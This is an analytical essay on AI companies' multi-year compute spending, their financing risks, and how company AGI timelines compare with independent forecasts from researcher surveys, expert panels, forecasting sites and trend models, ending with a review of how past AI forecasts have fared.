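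In July OpenAI prepared a presentation that put its spending on computing and infrastructure at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. In February it had told investors to expect about $600 billion. Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the two figures may not cover the same things. OpenAI's projected cash burn (spending minus income) fell from $305 billion to $278 billion between May and July because partners are paying for much of the construction. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost of Wall Street Journal reporting, gives a more recent figure of about $750 billion for computing through the end of the decade.

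On the July figures, OpenAI would spend an average of $171 billion a year on computing, more than three times its current annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reported that OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone is worth $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, which is also more than OpenAI's current annualised revenue.

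OpenAI expects revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If that growth came a year late, OpenAI would repeat its 2026 revenue and miss its 2030 revenue, which would lower the five-year total by about $314 billion regardless of the revenue expected in the years between. If spending stayed the same, cash burn over the period would more than double, to about $590 billion. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because OpenAI already earns at a higher rate than its 2026 total implies and would need less computing if it had fewer customers. But it could save money on computing only where its contracts let it reduce what it pays.

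OpenAI is already behind schedule, with annualised revenue at the end of November nearly 20% below its own plan for the quarter. It nevertheless expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027, with cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the 2026 cash burn about 80% above an earlier projection.

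The shortfall occurred because customers liked GPT-6 but were less enthusiastic about GPT-6.2. Freedom Bunker cites figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on the two rivals rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s. AI in general kept improving during those two months. A developer can be right about when the technology arrives and still have its revenue come late because customers went to a competitor.

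### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The four largest builders of data centres pay for them mostly with money from their established businesses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks these companies' capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers. Not all of this spending is for AI, and Amazon's includes warehouses.

| Company | Expected 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
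|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending), down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

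Much of this spending earns money from products that customers buy today, and ordinary demand, such as a bank renting servers, can be explained without AGI. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% in the third quarter to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua. Over the same period, Google's rose 103% to $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). The three companies' combined annualised revenue from these businesses is about $440 billion. Some of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is not entirely independent evidence of demand.

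Executives at Amazon and Google did not mention superintelligence on their October earnings calls, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon and Meta gave investors forecasts that can be checked without agreeing on a definition of AGI. Amazon justified its spending by forecasting that its cloud business could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and might reach $1 trillion in revenue in five to ten years. Meta said its Muse product was expensive to run, but that it expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

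Google also said that about 65% of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of around six years, and 35% on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. For each $100 billion it spends, Google therefore has to recover the $65 billion that goes on equipment by about 2032. That requires nearly $11 billion a year, plus enough to cover power, staff and a return for shareholders. Google needs customers to keep renting AI computing for those six years, which they could do whether or not anyone develops AGI.

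### Reading dates from the spending

A spending commitment sets a rough minimum for how much revenue a company needs and when. If the payments it can't cancel in a given year exceed what its current products would bring in at a cautious rate of growth, the gap has to be filled by better products, more customers or outside money. Anthropic's gap looks small in 2027 and harder to estimate around 2030, while OpenAI's is large from next year.

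Neither result gives a date for AGI. *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts Anthropic's 2028 revenue target at $190 billion to $200 billion. Amodei described to Patel a slow scenario in which powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2028 and revenue by then is in the low hundreds of billions. The target fits that scenario well, but it would also fit one in which Claude became steadily better at office work and powerful AI took until 2035.

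OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 is modest given Altman's date for AGI. Patel put human wages at around $50 trillion a year. If OpenAI has AGI in the charter's sense by the end of 2026, its forecast revenue of $350 billion four years later would be less than 1% of those wages. Slow adoption, low prices and competition could explain some of the difference, but the simplest explanation is that OpenAI's financial plan does not rely on AGI of that kind.

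The length of a computing contract is weak evidence of when a company expects AGI. A company certain that AGI would come in 2027 would want as much capacity as possible that year and care much less about 2036. But suppliers want long contracts to recover their building costs, so a long contract may reflect the supplier's bargaining power. Developers also buy capacity to avoid falling behind competitors. When Amodei questioned whether buying $1 trillion of computing a year was much better than buying $300 billion, Patel answered that it was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

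A developer that ordered too early would lose little if it could rent out its unused machines at a good price. But if demand came late across the industry, other developers would probably have spare machines at the same time. The Information was already reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates in early December. Because a surplus could also lower the chips' resale value, it would be unwise to count their full original price as security for a loan.

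Cancellable contracts are the weakest evidence. Anthropic's maximum payment to SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion in the September draft to $120.5 billion in the October prospectus, but most of the increase commits it to very little. Its firm commitments are stronger evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) found that about 80% of the earlier total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Purchase commitments alone, which exclude the Broadcom leases, grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in the amended prospectus. Anthropic evidently became much more confident during 2026 that it would have customers for the computing, but its $81 billion of annualised revenue might well be enough to explain that confidence.

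### Whether analysts expect the spending to pay

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only $9.4 billion to build a business with an operating profit. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave the most enthusiastic assessment, calling this "likely the most efficient scaling of a business in the history of capitalism", as quoted by Mowshowitz. The figures are strong evidence that Anthropic's past spending paid off. They are a weak guide to its future spending, because its computing bill for the first half of the year was $9 billion and it has to find $70 billion over the next 12 months.

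The filing also supports the optimists' view of the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after that cost, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. Anthropic used most of its computing for research and internal purposes. If revenue came late, it could therefore cut research and still serve customers at a profit, but it would risk falling behind with its next model.

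Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, took a moderately favourable view of the industry in October 2025. She thought AI companies had more capital and a clearer way of making money than internet companies had before the crash of 2000, but she called the useful lives of the assets an open question. Annual spending has grown greatly since then, so her assessment needs updating.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that to justify its $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion and gross margins (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of 40% to 50%. With margins below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of fair value fell by at least 70%. The November listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion, it is now about $540 billion to $700 billion, or seven to nine times October's annualised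 revenue.

Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expected Anthropic to be profitable for another quarter or two and then slip back into losses, according to Hindustan Times. He may well be right, but under Amodei's model, losses would occur whenever a large delivery of computing arrived before the customers for it. A year of falling revenue per dollar of computing would be more telling. That figure fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third, partly because of the expensive short-term capacity. Gary Marcus is more categorical, and sees no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its projections.

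Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will have capital spending of up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and a combined cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). To keep spending at that rate, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down their savings, though a shortfall in a year of heavy building doesn't mean the investment will fail.

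In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the large cloud companies' financing could come under strain "if expectations around future AI revenues were revised down", and it put their total AI-related exposure at more than $4 trillion (Bloomberg, *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, 2026). The Bank said the companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 and described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The debt is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with sound credit ratings (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

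Anthropic's finances are an example of what the Bank means by circular. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, and Anthropic will pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing. Anthropic also got 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from sales of Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If Anthropic's growth came a year late, Amazon could lose on its shares, its loans and its expected cloud sales at once.

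The Bank did not predict that AI revenue would disappoint, but a loss of confidence could slow the technology itself. Shetti and Basil reported in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* that Anthropic told investors some of its suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips. If that finance became unavailable, Anthropic said, its contracted capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. A forecast that assumes steadily growing computing power therefore also assumes that lenders will keep financing it.

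Investors were still willing to lend to Anthropic in the autumn, but at relatively high interest rates. Mowshowitz reports that its bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt yielded about 8.5%. Bondholders get the same interest whether Claude reaches general intelligence or only becomes a very good programmer, so that yield mostly reflects the risk that Anthropic won't have enough revenue when its bills fall due.

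## When independent researchers and analysts expect AGI

Researchers, professional forecasters and analysts, unlike lenders and suppliers, have estimated the date of AGI directly. Most of them sell neither chips nor models. Their central estimates run from 2027 to 2116. Much of that range comes from differences in the wording of the question, and most of the rest comes from disagreement over whether the recent acceleration in AI research will continue.

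### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey. In late 2023 they asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

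They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called full automation of labour. The answer was 2116, down from 2164 the year before, but still 69 years later than the answer to the previous, differently worded question.

The two answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task in 2047, they can do every job by then too. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a guide to reading the survey, describes both questions as asking when automation becomes feasible, so slow adoption shouldn't affect the answer. It seems more likely that people think of translating a page when they read "task" and of a surgeon or a nursery teacher when they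 read "occupation".

AI Impacts advises against quoting a single median. It suggests combining the answers about tasks and occupations and saying that researchers see a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. In 2023 the researchers also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, which is about when Anthropic said powerful AI might arrive.

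The 2047 date is easy to misread because Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence in two ways: as outperforming people at every task, and as doing most professions at least as well as a typical person. The second definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is much easier to meet. Even under a single definition, the date can shift by ten to 15 years depending on whether respondents are asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% or are given a year and asked for the chance.

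People who choose to work on AI may also be unusually hopeful about it. Forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, although Sarma and colleagues warn that the evidence for this pattern is limited. When researchers gave the date of 2047, it was 24 years away. They answered before developers had useful agents, and some of their nearer forecasts had already proved too slow. In 2022, they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

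The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about methods rather than dates in a survey of 475 people published in March 2025. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is strong evidence of doubt among researchers, but it can't be converted into a predicted year. It is also getting harder to judge whether the respondents were right, because developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning and agent software to the approaches that were current in early 2025.

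### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month so it can see when people change their minds. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and members of the public.

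Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI using one of the more exact definitions available. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must do two things:

- **Performance:** outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
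- **Cost:** run for no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

This is a stricter test than the one in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "most" valuable work, and the date is for a product rather than a laboratory result. The panellists themselves decide when AGI has arrived, which requires more than half of them to agree that it exists.

The median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Both groups gave these dates assuming that AGI would arrive before 2100, which they thought was 80% likely. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 falls to 20%, and their median moves to about 2057 if we interpolate between the published dates.

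2050 may be too late an estimate, given how quickly AI approached one of the panel's nearer-term forecasts. The institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

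Experts expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time that METR originally measured for 50% success, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. It may have done so already, because the gap Naam found between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work implies a benchmark-based estimate of nearly nine hours.

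Mathematics has also moved faster than the panel expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that in late 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. This is consistent with a 60% forecast, but it happened in the first of the 15 years the forecast covered.

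Murphy and colleagues noted that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were predicting. They also found that the variation in forecasts came about equally from disagreement between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty. An average therefore hides how widely the experts disagree and how unsure most of them are.

Panellists later raised their expectations. Among experts who answered both surveys, the share who thought AI by 2040 would most likely resemble a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% in summer 2025 to 53% in spring 2026. Panellists have not been asked the AGI question again since GPT-6 Astra came out.

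### Forecasting sites and market-research firms

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. In 2020 it forecast AGI for about 2070, and by early 2026 the forecast was about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues. On 4 September 2026, the day after the Astra release, the forecast was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026), a group that publishes forecasts. If the comment is accurate, the Metaculus date had barely moved in a year when several executives' dates came much closer.

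Forecasting sites need questions that someone can settle, so the best-known AGI question on Metaculus lists specific tests. A single system must pass a long Turing test, answer hard questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car using a robot. Sarma and colleagues describe these criteria as a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, and they expect narrow tests like these to produce earlier dates. The model car requirement may push dates later, because a system that could do every office job might still lack the dexterity to assemble the car.

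Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but that record may not carry over to an event without precedent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of structured argument. Real-money markets are also a problem for distant events because they tie up bettors' money until the answer is known. Few people trade on such questions, so a wealthy investor in AI could move the price to influence opinion.

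Market-research firms forecast something closer to the economy stage. Gartner's annual "hype cycle" sorts technologies into bands by how long they will take to reach mainstream, productive use. In 2024 it put AGI in the most distant band, more than ten years away. Because the forecast concerns mainstream use, a laboratory could build AGI in 2028 without contradicting it. Buyers can learn very little from the forecast, since the band has no upper limit or stated probability and Gartner assigned it before agents were very useful.

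### Models built on trends

Other forecasters extrapolate a steady trend to the level they associate with AGI. The most influential early example was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then projected when a developer could afford it. The model's median forecast was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that updated inputs move the median to around 2030, mainly because algorithmic efficiency and computing grew faster than Cotra had assumed.

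METR measures what AI can do instead of what it costs. It times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents try the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to how long the tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR found that horizons had been doubling every few months. If that trend continued, they would eventually reach a month or a year.

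The horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the 50% horizon is around 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter. Naam's much larger shortfall, which he says widened between June and October 2026, partly reflects his 80% standard. All three may accurately describe different work, but none establishes the horizon at which AI would count as AGI.

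The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, first used time horizons, then looked for something better. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to the project's first milestone, the Automated Coder. The project defines this as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

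Their preferred method since August has been to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the "uplift" is 2, and the extra speed is 1. The simple version of the model assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

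Nobody knows the formula's inputs very well. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in an internal survey. The table shows how the forecast changes if we start from these figures in August 2026 and keep the requirement at 20.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
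|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's range) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The three-year range is narrower than the surveys' ranges, which counts in the method's favour, but the range depends on the assumption that the extra speed keeps doubling. The forecasters use judgement to adjust their published dates for things the model leaves out, such as shortages of training data. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%.

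### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The project changed its dates several times in 2026, and it also changed the milestone it emphasised. Any one of its dates is likely to mislead people if quoted without the month it was given and the milestone it refers to.

| Published | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
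| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |
| November 2026 | AI that automates all white-collar work | Around the end of 2027 |

The April revision comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the newest figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The last row covers Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the project's nearest equivalent to AGI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives individual estimates of between 35% and 65% for the chance that it arrives before 2028, so the authors' medians fall on both sides of that date.

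They changed their minds mainly because METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the old pace, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Roughly, a pace 1.9 times normal is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.

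This is a larger effect than staff working 1.7 times as fast, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments and faster staff don't create more chips. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated from the new data in several ways. A straight line through recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating from the speed-ups reported by staff gave mid-2028. A chart of how much of its research Anthropic has automated pointed to late 2027. They got the earliest date, February 2027, by running the full model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had the effect METR estimated.

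The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use information from Anthropic and several depend on the same METR estimate. The February date also comes from runs that the model had rated very unlikely three months earlier. When a model gave such low odds to what happened, something in it is probably wrong, and those runs may be wrong about the following year as well. The forecasters acknowledge that they published quickly, might have made errors, and have no firm explanation for why the model failed. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although Amodei had asked the industry in September to slow down.

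Outsiders cannot check the key evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the data could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Cotra, who now works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for much more and better evidence. The calculation that produced 1.7 gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range, which would be a far less remarkable result.

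In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but not by as much as some have. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that people who were paying attention to the laboratories should have updated months before METR prompted them to. That is a fair criticism of forecasters such as Eli Lifland, whose median moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a week.

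### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun's objection that language is the easy part also applies to the trend lines. In his view, models could keep improving at language indefinitely without reaching human-level intelligence.

Part of LeCun's reasoning is a calculation he gave in a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. A large language model of the time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person around 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second. That adds up to roughly 1,000 trillion bytes, or 50 times as much data as the model's text. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world comes from watching and touching it, and that text leaves this knowledge out because nobody needs to write it down.

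One objection is that most of what a child sees is repetitive, so a byte of video carries much less information than a byte of text. LeCun replies that the repetition is useful, since a system can learn how the world works only if some things in it are predictable. A harder objection is that people blind from birth grow up intelligent with a fraction of the data. But they still have touch and movement, which language models don't.

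LeCun also argues that language models' errors accumulate. A model writes one token at a time, and if each token has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, an answer of 100,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun proposes a system that uses a world model to choose between possible actions. His new company is trying to build one, so he too has a commercial interest in this dispute.

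Some of LeCun's specific claims have failed. In 2022 he told Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but ordinary chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. The results of 2026 are stronger evidence against his argument about errors. Agents now complete tasks with very long chains of steps, which they could not do if mistakes simply accumulated. They run their code, see that it fails and fix it, and the formula does not account for these corrections. In March 2025 he told the Big Technology podcast that language models would have huge memories but would not invent solutions to new problems. The Navier–Stokes result directly contradicts that claim, unless he counts the agents and proof checkers as something other than a language model.

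His argument about the physical world has not been refuted in the same way, because proofs and software provide no evidence about it. It still counts against predicted dates for machines that can do every task, such as 2047 in Grace's survey.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill with enough data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. His puzzles are meant to be easy for people and unfamiliar to machines, so that memorised answers don't help.

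In 2024 Chollet regarded language models mostly as stores of memorised patterns that would fail on new problems. He partly changed his view that December, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first set of puzzles, and accepted that it could adapt to tasks it had not seen. He predicted, correctly at the time, that the next version would still be hard for o3. But GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on the third version, which largely refutes the claim that systems built on language models can't cope with unfamiliar environments.

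Chollet also offered a test of his position in December 2024, writing that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a high score on one version of his benchmark isn't enough to establish AGI. It matters more how long it takes to find a new weakness and how long that weakness lasts. His point about efficiency also still applies, because even a score of 99.9% doesn't show how much a system practiced on similar games, and employees are expected to learn new tasks without extensive practice.

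### Company dates beside independent ones

The table below pairs company dates with the independent forecast whose definition is closest. None of the matches is exact.

| What the company dated | Company date | Closest independent forecast | Independent median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an internal system Altman would call AGI | End of 2026 | Metaculus: general AI | February 2033 | 6 years |
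| OpenAI: an AI researcher working under supervision | March 2028 | AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Company up to about 1 year later |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 to early 2028, at the earliest | AI Futures Project: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Around the end of 2027 | 1 year or less |
| Microsoft: most white-collar computer tasks automated | By August 2027 | Forecasting Research Institute experts: AGI in non-physical work | 2050 | 23 years |
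| Google DeepMind: AGI with every human cognitive ability | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Forecasting Research Institute experts: AGI in non-physical work | 2050 | 21 to 22 years |

The size of the gap depends much more on which independent group we choose than on which company. If we compare Anthropic with the Forecasting Research Institute's experts instead, the gap grows to 22 or 23 years. If we compare Google DeepMind with the AI Futures Project, Hassabis's date is the later one by a year or two. Some of the gaps are also exaggerated, because Amodei gave an earliest date rather than a median, and Suleyman's "most" tasks is an easier standard to meet than the panel's 90% of tasks in every occupation.

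The row on AI research is the most surprising. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is later than the independent forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, even though only OpenAI's system would need supervision. Either OpenAI knows about obstacles that outsiders have missed, or it has chosen a target it is fairly confident of hitting.

Neither independent group deserves complete trust. The panel is broad and uses a careful definition, but it answered before the summer's acceleration, and its short-range forecasts have been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most people's forecasts were also too slow over the 18 months it examined, with company leaders the main exception. The AI Futures Project has the newest evidence, but its forecasters come from a small community that worries about this exact outcome,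 and they rely heavily on data that one company would not publish. It would be reasonable to treat 2027 as a serious possibility for automated AI research and 2050 as too late a median date for AI that can do most computer work. That leaves a range of many years, which nothing published so far narrows much.

Independent forecasts help test the suspicion that executives shorten their timelines to raise money. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, and the institute's panel raised its expectations over roughly the same period that Hassabis shortened his timeline. Neither Kokotajlo nor the panel was selling shares in an AI lab, so fundraising can't fully explain the shorter timelines. However, forecasters do listen to executives, and the evidence that influenced them most in November came from inside Anthropic.

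Companies could make the comparison much easier by predicting what should happen on the way to powerful AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, tries to restate it in terms that events could prove wrong, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. It also calls for intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders start checking Anthropic's schedule in 2025 instead of waiting until the predicted date.

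## How past forecasts have fared

Many forecasts about AI have now reached their deadlines. Most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. Company leaders usually predicted the right developments but expected them somewhat too early, and they were much less accurate about the effect on jobs.

### How to score a forecast

A scorer should settle the wording, the deadline and the deciding evidence before looking at the outcome. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, marks this as missed because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024. The number of radiologists is a good test of Hinton's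 advice but a poor test of his forecast, which was that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists do. To score the forecast, we would need to compare the error rates of deep learning and radiologists in 2021.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, has stricter rules for its forecasts: each must name an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away, and the wording is never edited afterwards. The next report grades each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a reason. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partials get half credit. The writers grade themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials. Most of the forecasts were about unlikely events, so a 48% hit rate is a better result than it would be for safe predictions that nothing unusual will happen.

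Most of the forecasters' errors were about timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and this happened later than they predicted. A scorer should record how late a predicted event was, because a buyer can postpone a contract if a product comes nine months late but needs a different plan if it never comes.

Counting hits and misses can favour the worse forecaster. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem in 2025, and Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks that forecast as false. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, about nine months after the deadline. The median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

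### Todd's review

Todd's October 2026 review uses that survey as one of its comparisons. The review covers 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself. Several of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| What they forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
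| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
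| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | The *AI 2027* scenario | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks, so most missed by even more than he did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

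The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 resolved questions from an earlier tournament and also found that people had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly in politics and economics, where it is usually right to assume that things will change slowly.

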